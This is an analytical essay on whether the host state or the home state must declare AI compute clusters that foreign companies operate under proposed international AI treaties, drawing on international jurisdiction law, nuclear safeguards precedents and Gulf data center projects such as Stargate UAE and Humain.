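# Which state must declare an AI compute cluster that a foreign company operates

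## The duty to declare a cluster, and why a foreign operator complicates it

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work together on one task. Companies train the largest AI models on such clusters, and several proposed treaties would oblige states to declare their clusters, which means formally reporting them to an international body. No treaty requiring such declarations is in force, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". The rules about which state has authority over a company, however, are already law.

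Most drafts treat every cluster as connected to exactly one state. Many are, but companies also build abroad, as US firms have been doing in the Gulf. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the partnership that Microsoft formed in 2024 with G42, the leading AI firm in the United Arab Emirates. A cluster of this kind has a host state, where it is located, and a home state, which is the state of nationality of the operating company or of the parent that controls it. Either state, or both, could owe the declaration.

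### Why the proposals begin with declarations

Inspectors can check what a chip is doing only after someone has told them where it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore start by locating the chips. States would report their chips and let inspectors count them at a starting date, and cameras or on-chip security features would then keep track of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give verifiers two tasks. Verifiers check that the declared (self-reported) uses of large amounts of computing power are what the declarer claims, and that no undeclared uses exist, for example in hidden data centers. The second task depends on the first, because an inspector who finds a warehouse full of chips cannot call it a violation without knowing what the state had declared.

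Outsiders have so far managed to compile only part of the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the company that owns them, but identified the facilities that house only 15%. It was looking only for large sites, so a determined intelligence service would do better. Still, the gap suggests that it is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is, and the home state tends to know the owner while the host state knows the location. Koopmanschap and Barten expect declarations made when a state joins to bring most existing capacity under control, with detection reserved for whatever stays hidden.

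### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. It has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The agreement would halt the training of AI systems that might lead to superintelligence, under a coalition led by the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would receive the declarations. The drafters offer the text as an illustration and call many of its numbers guesses.

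Article II, on definitions, measures clusters in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. The agreement covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

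Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. The last test has no distance limit, so chips in two countries could in principle form one cluster, and the text contains no rule for dividing it between two registers.

The drafters chose the number 16 with training times in mind. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP and an outright ban at 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban, so a small unreported cluster could do little harm quickly. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would pass the banned level in under three hours.

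Article V sets out the duty to declare, and its first paragraph requires each party to ensure that all covered clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in facilities declared to the technical body and open to monitoring. Parties have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find their clusters, make an inventory and consolidate the chips into those facilities. By the same deadline, each party must submit a register of "their" clusters, followed by an updated one at least every 90 days. Each entry lists the chips' location, type and quantity, any available serial numbers or other unique identifiers, and the interconnects. A party that plans to move chips, at home or across a border, must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

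Governments own few of these machines, so the information has to start with the operator, the company that runs the cluster. An appendix to the draft would require every person and organization with a cluster above the threshold to report it to the domestic authorities. This company report binds the company under national law only. The authorities compare it with the sales records of chip makers and server vendors, inspect doubtful sites and interview technicians. Information that passes these checks goes into the state's register and becomes a declaration, for whose accuracy the state answers to the other parties. The technical body would then pass the register unfiltered to the United States and China.

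This chain runs through one government when a local firm operates the cluster in its own country, but through two when the operator is foreign. Both governments can require a company report about the same chips, under their own laws and quite possibly in different formats, and the draft has no rule for which of them sends the entry on. They would have little time to agree on one, because the appendix schedules clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents for the first day.

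The duty to declare matters even for the biggest sites, which satellites can find anyway, because a satellite image doesn't show serial numbers or create any obligation. Under Article VII the parties accept continuous on-site verification at declared clusters, so deciding which state must declare a cluster also decides which state must let the inspectors in.

### A phrase without a definition

Article II defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction", although Articles IV, V and VIII rely heavily on the word. MIRI's own summary, published half a year later, repeats "within their jurisdiction" without defining it. The omission may be innocent. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law", and both versions leave a good deal to later negotiation.

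Other proposals do not appear to fill the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight from 2024 and 2025, including MIRI's draft. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how the chips are used, so the proposals nearly agree on requiring declarations. But Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility and set aside legal and sovereignty frictions. Baker and colleagues concentrate on how to test a declaration once it exists. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. That is a sensible place to start, but it helps little with an American company's cluster in a third country.

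Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to addressing this question. Belfield asks how a government can ensure the safety of systems trained "within its territory, or by companies headquartered in its territory". The first condition is the host state's basis for regulating a cluster, and the second is the home state's. But the passage concerns domestic regulation, and a government that followed it would cover both kinds of system. If every government did so, two of them would supervise the same foreign-operated cluster, and the passage provides no way to rank their claims.

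### Jurisdiction to prescribe and jurisdiction to enforce

When a treaty leaves a legal term undefined, readers usually turn to general international law, where "jurisdiction" covers two powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a state's authority to make rules for conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience by inspection, seizure or arrest, which it can lack even where it has jurisdiction to prescribe.

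The classic authority is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *The Case of the S.S. Lotus* (1927). According to the text on WorldCourts, the dispute arose from a collision on the high seas between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons, over the collision. France argued that Turkey had no jurisdiction over him and asked for reparation. The court found that Turkey had not acted in conflict with international law.

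In the *Lotus* judgment, the court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless some rule permits it. The court added that this does not by itself prevent a state from exercising jurisdiction at home over things that happened abroad. A home state can therefore order its company to file a company report on chips in another country, and can fine the company at its headquarters for refusing, but it cannot send inspectors to count the chips unless the host state agrees.

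How much freedom the second half gives is disputed. The *Lotus* judgment is famous for the idea that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, and Wani (2026) starts from that reputation in a Japanese-language re-examination of the case. In practice, states now usually cite a recognized ground for their claims. The two grounds that matter most for clusters are territory and nationality, and neither was new in 1927. Even Judge Altamira, who dissented because Turkey's claim seemed to him to stretch the accepted exceptions too far, took "territorial and national jurisdiction" as the established principle.

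Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over persons, things and conduct on its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), which draws on a standard American restatement of the law, extends this authority to conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside the state. The host state's claim to jurisdiction over a cluster is straightforward because the building, chips and power supply are all on its territory, where it can also enforce its rules.

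States rely less often on nationality jurisdiction, which is their authority over their own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. It gives a company's home state what *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* calls a "hook" into the data centers the company operates abroad. The same paper cautions that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily gain control of the hardware or the data. If the operator is a locally incorporated subsidiary, whether the parent company's home state has nationality jurisdiction over it depends on which test of company nationality one applies.

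### One cluster, two states

In a hypothetical case, a company incorporated in state H owns 60% of a local company in state T. The local company is a subsidiary, a separate legal person that the parent controls, whereas a branch would be part of the parent itself. The subsidiary runs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in T. H has another 900,000 at home, and T has another 200,000 run by its own firms, so the two countries together have 1.2 million.

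Suppose first that "within their jurisdiction" means "on their territory". H then declares 900,000 and T declares 300,000, because the subsidiary's cluster is in T, regardless of who owns the subsidiary.

Now suppose the phrase covers every ground on which a state may claim authority, including nationality, and that H's authority over the parent is enough to include the subsidiary's chips. H then declares 1 million. T still declares 300,000, because H's claim does not end T's territorial jurisdiction.

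| Reading of "within their jurisdiction" | H declares | T declares | Sum of the declarations | Units that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory only | 900,000 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Territory and nationality | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,200,000 |

T's figure is the same in both rows, so the disagreement is over whether H must also declare the cluster. If both states are parties, the wider reading causes some confusion because the 100,000 units appear in two registers. If T is not a party, the narrower reading leaves nobody with a duty to declare the cluster. The draft has a separate presumption against selling chips to non-parties, but that would not bring back chips already there.

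The registers could also fall short even if both states are parties to the treaty. Article V requires a register of "their" clusters, and T might take that to mean the clusters of its own firms and enter 200,000. If H enters only the 900,000 on its territory, the subsidiary's machines appear in neither register. T would have the weaker legal argument, because the article's first paragraph covers every cluster within T's jurisdiction. But an honest misunderstanding between two ministries would cause the same omission.

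Other parts of the draft offer some guidance, most of which favors territory. The appendix on finding chips makes each country responsible for locating all covered clusters "within its borders". Article X relies on the country where a suspected site is located to grant access for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit. The commentary on Article VIII describes a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, so "jurisdiction" evidently means a place there. This example is the closest the draft comes to the case of H and T. Each state is held responsible for its own part of the activity, but the rule concerns banned research and doesn't apply to registers.

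Other passages suggest the opposite. Article I requires the parties to prevent the development of superintelligence within their "borders and jurisdictions", and "jurisdictions" would add nothing if it meant the same as "borders". Article IV requires a party to report large training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes H's parent company wherever its chips are. If the parent trained a model on the cluster in T, H could have to report the training run under Article IV while only T declared the hardware under Article V. The wording also changed slightly between versions. The earlier commentary on If Anyone Builds It would let data centers stay in private hands, overseen by "the domestic government" and the treaty body. Scher and colleagues replaced this in the November text with "the relevant parties", which could be one state or two.

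The territorial reading seems to fit Article V as a whole better, largely because under the *Lotus* judgment H cannot consolidate chips in T, or ensure that a building there stays open to monitoring, without T's consent. The register requires only information, which H can demand from the parent company at its headquarters in H. A negotiator could therefore keep the duties over facilities territorial and still ask H for a register entry, but the November draft uses one undefined phrase for the whole article.

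## How much computing power companies operate outside their home countries

The gap in the November draft matters more if companies run many clusters abroad. US companies may operate about half of the data center capacity outside the United States, if investment is a fair measure of capacity. This rough estimate comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which covers 775 data center projects in 123 countries. How far a treaty negotiator can rely on it depends on the paper's method.

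### How the researchers counted

In the second and third quarters of 2024, the researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", giving data centers, supercomputers, sovereign clouds and partnerships with large companies as examples. When Perplexity gave no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and copied nothing from the AI-written summaries. The question's wording probably skewed the sample toward projects that governments sponsor or advertise and away from ordinary commercial sites, which ministries have no reason to announce.

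A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services. The researchers started from a list of well-known firms, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Oracle from the United States and Huawei and Alibaba from China, and checked what each firm did in each project. Firms that supplied only money or hardware didn't count. This test is looser than requiring a company to run the cluster day to day. The list includes Equinix, for example, which mainly rents out space for other companies' machines. The researchers assigned nationality by headquarters, which is only one of several possible legal tests.

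Most projects publish neither the number of their chips nor their computing power, so the researchers used reported investment as a stand-in. A simple count would give a ministry's server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. The stand-in assumes that capacity rises in proportion to spending, although large buyers get discounts and construction costs more in some countries than in others. It also can't tell money spent on AI chips from money spent on land or ordinary servers. The projects add up to $360 billion, with these shares:

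| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, at home and abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only (part of the row above) | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Domestic, other than Chinese | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

"AI projects" are those that public sources described as having AI applications, so the last two columns depend on what developers chose to advertise.

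### What the shares imply for declarations

US firms, Chinese firms outside China and other foreign firms together operate about 36% of the projects (roughly 280), which account for 49% of the investment. Two states could have a claim to each of these projects. (The paper's higher figure of 53% for foreign-operated investment includes Chinese firms working in China.) The 36% and 49% are minimums for the sample, because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. If all of those had foreign operators, the shares would rise to 89% of projects and 85% of investment.

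The foreign-operated capacity is also concentrated. The average US-operated project has about four times the reported investment of the average project run by firms from other countries. Firms from countries other than the United States and China account for 12% of the projects but almost none of the investment. A rule for foreign operators would therefore determine which state declares a fairly small number of very large sites, along with many small ones that might still exceed a threshold of 16 H100s.

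The researchers also estimate how much of the world's capacity the US government could reach, either through its territory or through its companies. They take an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add 48% of the remaining 46%, for a total of 76%. The second part of the sum is relevant to declarations because it implies that US companies operate about 22% of the world's capacity outside the United States. But Synergy's figure covers only hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the big cloud companies, so the sum combines two different populations.

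None of these numbers is a count of clusters, because one entry may be a campus with several facilities and another may be a data center without AI chips. The sample includes both working sites and planned ones, some of which will never open. Setbacks such as delays or cancellations were reported for 12% of the projects overall and 36% of those in Russia. Some governments deliberately underreport their supercomputers. The researchers identify China as a gap in their data and expect their figures to understate what Chinese companies operate. They also stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before companies announced the largest projects in the Gulf.

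### Newer data on sites, owners and users

Epoch AI has since opened a public database of the largest AI data centers, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's staff estimate each site's power, computing capacity and construction schedule from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Entries can list the owner and the user of the chips separately, which the survey of 775 projects did not do when it assigned operators.

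Epoch AI's database groups buildings differently from the November draft. It treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or facility operator, even if no network connects them. Two unconnected halls eight kilometers apart could therefore be one data center in the database but two clusters under the draft.

Satellite images are good evidence of a site's location and cooling capacity, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that the chip owner and the user may remain unclear. In its worldwide chip count, Epoch AI traced most chips to an owner but few to a building. A declaration would have to combine these two kinds of record. Until someone combines them, the database can help check individual foreign-operated sites, but it can't replace a survey of 123 countries.

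Companies will probably operate more AI data centers outside their home countries. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), a Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, and US companies are looking abroad for some of their capacity. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are competing to host it.

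### Stargate UAE

The largest Gulf project is Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that the UAE and US presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) identifies G42 as the leader of the consortium, which includes US partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

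Khazna Data Centers, which the Emirati company G42 (2025) describes as one of its own companies, is developing the site, and G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster (official announcement, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). Ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but mentions reported export agreements under which G42, Oracle or both could buy the chips.

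The UAE is the host state, and the United States is the home state of both operators. If G42 owns the chips, the UAE would be both the host state and the home state under a treaty based on ownership. If Oracle owned some of them, the cluster would have owners from two countries.

Perhaps none of this capacity is running yet. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), published on October 26, reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026, and Epoch AI's entry of November 23 listed the site as still under construction. An undated satellite reading by Epoch AI shows two partly built halls, no operating power and no clear sign of further buildings.

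The announced capacity is much larger. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will provide about 2 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. Adding that one project to the 2024 survey would raise the US-operated share of investment from 48% to about 53%, if nothing else changed. The projection may be too high, because the reported agreements allow 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Two years of purchases would reach 2 million H100-equivalents only if each chip matched ten H100s.

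### The plan after the Iranian attacks

Plans for the other four gigawatts are less certain. During the war that began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Strikes in March damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered by September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed its supposed location on a map.

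Emirati officials then began to reconsider the campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources. The original plan was a single 10-square-mile site. Four of the six said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. An industry executive and another person expected the first gigawatt to go ahead where it is, with added protection.

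Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42 did not directly deny the report. It said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

Spreading the halls across the UAE would not change the host state, but it would make declarations more useful and harder to obtain. One campus could become many register entries, or a single cluster spread over several sites if fast links let the halls work on one task. Satellite images would show less of a hall inside a mountain, so inspectors would depend more on what the state had told them. And a government whose data centers have just been bombed may be reluctant to send a list of exact locations to an international body, especially one that forwards it to other governments.

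### Microsoft's data centers in the UAE

Microsoft already has chips running in the United Arab Emirates, equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s. US export licenses approved in September 2025 allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, in the form of newer GB300 chips. Microsoft expected to have spent $7.3 billion in the country from 2023 to the end of 2025, including $4.6 billion on data centers and $1.5 billion on a stake in G42, according to Microsoft (2025).

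Nvidia rates an A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of an H100's rate. If Microsoft used the same measure, it had the equivalent of about 6,800 H100s in the UAE in late 2025 and permission for another 19,000. The 6,800 figure is far smaller than the plans for Stargate UAE, but it is over 400 times the threshold in the November draft. Microsoft spreads the chips over several data centers, so the size of any one cluster is unknown.

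The roles are simpler here because Microsoft presumably both owns and operates the chips. It describes the data centers as its own, holds the licenses and runs the machines. Its customers, which include Emirati public bodies and companies, use the chips to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Another company may own the site in the next stage. Nukta's *Microsoft boosts UAE footprint* reports that Microsoft was working with Khazna to add 200 megawatts by 2026. This planned capacity should be counted separately from installed chips.

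Microsoft and G42 also have what Microsoft calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which commits both to US standards on security, export controls and checks on customers. Despite the name, the parties are the two companies. They drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, so some of the information a declaration needs may already exist in a form the two governments have discussed.

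Despite the war, Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion on data centers and backup cables in the Gulf by 2030 (Warner, 2026, *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*). It has scheduled a cloud region, a group of linked data centers, to open in Saudi Arabia in November 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

### Humain and its American partners

Saudi Arabia has concentrated most of its AI ambitions in one company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, although Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) puts the state oil company Aramco's stake at 49%. Humain is Saudi in either case, so when it runs a cluster in Riyadh, the host state is also its home state. Another state is involved only through Humain's partners.

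AWS is the clearest case. In November 2025, it and Humain announced that they would provide and manage up to 150,000 AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) at a Riyadh site they call an AI Zone. *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later commitment of up to 50 megawatts by 2028. The $5.3 billion in the title is for a separate AWS cloud region, due to open in December 2026. AWS, an American company, and Humain, a Saudi one, will operate the AI Zone together. It is unclear who will own the building and the chips.

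The two figures announced for the AI Zone, 50 megawatts and 150,000 accelerators, are inconsistent. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia is for 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), or about 3 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, 50 megawatts would power about 16,000 chips. Amazon's Trainium chips, which would fill part of the site, may need less power, but 150,000 accelerators could use only a third of a kilowatt each. A treaty body that relied on press releases could therefore misjudge the capacity of a single site by a factor of about nine.

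Of the 84 megawatts in the plan with Nvidia, 50 are for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. If Humain owns and runs the machines, there is no foreign operator, and a treaty based only on who operates a cluster would treat this one as purely Saudi, even though a US company uses most of it. The customer might also be AWS, in which case the two sets of 50 megawatts could be the same one.

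Very little of Humain's planned capacity is ready. The company says it is on schedule for more than 6 gigawatts, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية. By September it had begun work with the developer DataVolt on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October it was still inviting bids to build another 100 megawatts in Riyadh. In November a state fund agreed to lend it up to $373 million for grid connections sized for a future gigawatt, and up to $293 million for chips that would draw only about 25 megawatts.

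### Which company's nationality counts

| Project | Site | Chip owner | Operator | User | Running in late 2026 | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Khazna (G42) | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | None confirmed | 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft; Khazna for some new capacity | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft | Cloud customers | At least 6,800 H100-equivalents in late 2025 | 19,000 more under license; 200 megawatts with Khazna |
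| AWS and Humain AI Zone | Unclear | Unclear | AWS and Humain | Cloud customers | None confirmed | Up to 50 megawatts by 2028 |
| Humain's expansion with Nvidia | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Unnamed US company and others | None confirmed; first chips due in late 2026 | Up to 84 megawatts |

For two of these four projects, which states could have to declare depends on whether the rule applies to the owner's, operator's or user's state. If it applied to the owner's state, the United States would probably no longer be a candidate for Stargate UAE. It would be a candidate for Humain's expansion with Nvidia only if the rule applied to the user's state.

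In the survey of 775 projects, US companies operate 48% of the investment outside the United States, but they have some role, whether as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier, in 68% of it. For projects with reported AI applications, the 68% rises to 93%. Hardware suppliers account for an unknown part of the gap between operating and having some role, and few treaty drafters would want Nvidia's home state to declare every cluster that uses Nvidia chips. But if a treaty said "companies involved in" instead of "companies operating", the United States would have a claim to nearly every large AI project in the sample.

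## Territorial jurisdiction: the host state declares

The easiest rule to apply to the Gulf projects would require the state where the chips are located to declare them. The UAE would declare Stargate UAE and Microsoft's data centers, and Saudi Arabia would declare whatever Humain and AWS build in Riyadh. Nobody would first have to find out who owns the chips. The legal basis is the territorial principle, which gives the host state authority over a site regardless of the operator's nationality.

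According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, states commonly rely on territorial jurisdiction for data centers. A declaration rule should use the cluster's physical location, which usually identifies one state. It should not extend to conduct abroad that has effects at home. People in every country may use a model trained in Abu Dhabi, so dozens of states could claim the same cluster on the basis of such effects.

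### What "jurisdiction or control" adds

A state can have authority over places outside its territory, such as a leased base, a ship or a satellite. Treaties therefore often extend a duty to places under a state's "jurisdiction or control". "Control" covers places a state runs in practice, such as land its army occupies, whether or not it has legal title to them.

Nuclear safeguards are the closest existing model: the accounting and inspection measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. The IAEA negotiates its agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states from a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 1 obliges the state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities "within its territory, under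 its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere", a phrase taken from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover this material.

The clause doesn't mention owners. The IAEA later explained to its General Conference that INFCIRC/153 replaced earlier safeguards agreements, which applied to particular facilities, with a system for a country's whole fuel cycle. A state with an INFCIRC/153 agreement can't leave out a plant just because a foreign company owns it.

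The clause also says "its control", meaning the state's. On a natural reading, a plant abroad does not come under a state's control just because a private company from that state runs it. A later type of safeguards agreement, the additional protocol, supports this reading. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states requires each state to declare certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere" if that state funds, specifically authorizes or controls it, or has it done on its behalf. The UK government (2018) accepted similar wording, limited to research with some connection to a non-nuclear-weapon state. These duties extend abroad, but they depend on what the government has done, so a company's nationality alone does not trigger them.

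If an AI treaty borrowed that wording, the United States would have to declare a cluster it had paid for in Abu Dhabi, but perhaps not one Microsoft had paid for. The drafters would need to be careful with "specifically authorized", because Microsoft ships chips to the UAE under US export licenses, and someone could argue that a license to export chips authorizes the cluster built from them.

Another weakness of the formula is that it joins its grounds with "or" and doesn't rank them. A leased base can be on one state's territory and under another's control, so the formula covers both states. The United Nations International Law Commission's draft on hazardous activities refers to activities "in the territory or otherwise under the jurisdiction or control of a State". The word "otherwise" suggests that territory is the normal case and the other grounds fill gaps. But even this wording doesn't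 decide which state acts when two qualify.

### Nuclear plants with foreign owners

Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, enriches uranium near Eunice, New Mexico. When production began, *URENCO begins enrichment in the United States* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) identified the plant's owner as LES, a wholly owned subsidiary of Urenco Ltd. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses the plant and sends the plant's accounting reports to the IAEA, and Urenco's home governments don't report on it.

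This is only a partial precedent for declaring clusters. The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, last reviewed in December 2020, lists the plant among those that report to the IAEA but are not under IAEA inspection. The NPT also does not require the United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, to accept safeguards. Its voluntary agreement, which the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes, covers facilities "within the United States" and excludes those with direct national security significance. That scope is purely territorial and therefore narrower than the standard formula.

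A home government can still visit as a guest of the host state. In its *Invitation to Visit the Urenco, USA Enrichment Facility*, the NRC asked Germany's economy ministry to send representatives to Eunice in March 2025.

Akkuyu, Turkey's first nuclear power plant, is a better match. The Russian state company Rosatom is building it under a model in which the builder also owns and operates the plant. Under a 2010 agreement between the two governments, the Russian share must remain at least 51%, according to the IAEA's *Türkiye* (2022). The project company is nevertheless Turkish and subject to all applicable Turkish law. Turkey's *Nuclear Regulation Law* (2022) allows only Turkish citizens and companies established under Turkish law to receive licenses, and requires anyone who carries out nuclear activities to comply with Turkey's safeguards treaties.

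Turkey has its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA under the NPT. Together these rules imply that Turkey, not Russia, accounts to the IAEA for the fuel at Akkuyu. The first fuel arrived in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Permission granted for commissioning work on Akkuyu 2*. An AI host could copy the licensing rule by letting only local companies operate large clusters. It would then always have a company in its jurisdiction that it could order to file a company report.

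### Inspectors need the host's consent

The usual case for host declaration has three premises, and the one with the most legal support is that inspectors need the host state's consent. The *Lotus* rule against enforcement abroad bars another state's inspectors from entering without it, and an international body also needs consent, by treaty or in some other form. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore classes on-site inspection of data centers as "access-dependent". Its model is New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, which provided for 18 inspections a year to count specific hardware.

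Host states tend to keep some control over inspections even after agreeing to them. Turkey admits only IAEA inspectors it has approved, and a Turkish official accompanies them. In the United States, an NRC employee accompanies the inspectors, and the IAEA normally notifies the State Department before a visit.

But a treaty can separate the duty to declare from the duty to admit inspectors. At the Urenco plant, for example, the IAEA already receives the accounts but does not inspect. In principle, the United States could declare Microsoft's chips in the UAE while the UAE admits inspectors. This would work as long as the two governments agreed on the facts. If the UAE replied that the hall was empty or was a military site, the United States could not prove its declaration.

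So the premise requires the host to admit inspectors, but only makes it convenient for the host to declare as well. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues links inspection and declaration more closely, because it lets the treaty body order a party to consolidate its chips into fewer declared facilities, which only the host can do.

### The host has the records

A large data center needs building permits and a grid connection, and imported chips pass through customs. The host state's agencies hold the records of all three, and its planning office may have the floor plans years before any construction is visible in satellite images.

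The records are less useful for identifying the chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80% of data center power goes to work other than AI. AI's share has surely grown since then, but a grid connection still shows only that a building uses a lot of electricity. Small clusters may not show up at all. Sixteen H100s in two standard servers draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, which a utility would hardly notice in an office building. Customs officers may record a shipment of servers without knowing which hall they go to, and smuggled chips leave no customs record.

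A host can fix much of this by law. Turkey's nuclear regulator can demand any information it needs from a licensed company, in any format. It can also inspect without notice at any hour and extend its inquiries to contractors and suppliers. A data center regulator with the same powers could obtain serial numbers from OpenAI or Microsoft without asking the US government. Some hosts may lack the staff to use such powers. The 2024 survey found data center projects in 123 countries, and some of those governments would have to build an inspectorate from nothing.

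It is harder for the host state to learn what the chips are running, but the draft's register doesn't require that information. Article IV covers reports on use and requires a party to submit all the code and data for a large training run, along with an estimate of the computation, before the run starts.

If the host alone had to send that report, the UAE would be handing over OpenAI's training code, which the US government would be unlikely to accept. The objection is therefore much stronger when the host has to report on training than when it only has to declare hardware. A treaty could require the host to provide the hardware register and the home state to provide the training report.

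### One site has one host

A building normally stands in one country, so if every host declares only the chips on its territory, no two states declare the same chip. This is an advantage over rules based on owners or operators, which can involve two companies from different countries, as at Stargate UAE. But the draft counts clusters, and a cluster can extend beyond one building.

Suppose two neighboring states each have 12 H100s, and the operator networks all 24 to work on one task. The draft's definition makes them one cluster, above the threshold of 16. If each state applies the threshold only to the chips on its own territory, it will count 12 and declare nothing. If each state declares the whole cluster, the registers will show a total of 48 chips.

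Article V addresses part of this problem by letting small groups of chips stay outside declared facilities only if nobody networks them into a covered cluster. For a network that crosses a border, a workable rule would apply the threshold to the whole cluster and then have each host declare its own 12 chips, with a reference to the other site. The two registers would then total 24 chips. Neither host can see the site in the other country, so the company's report would have to list linked sites abroad.

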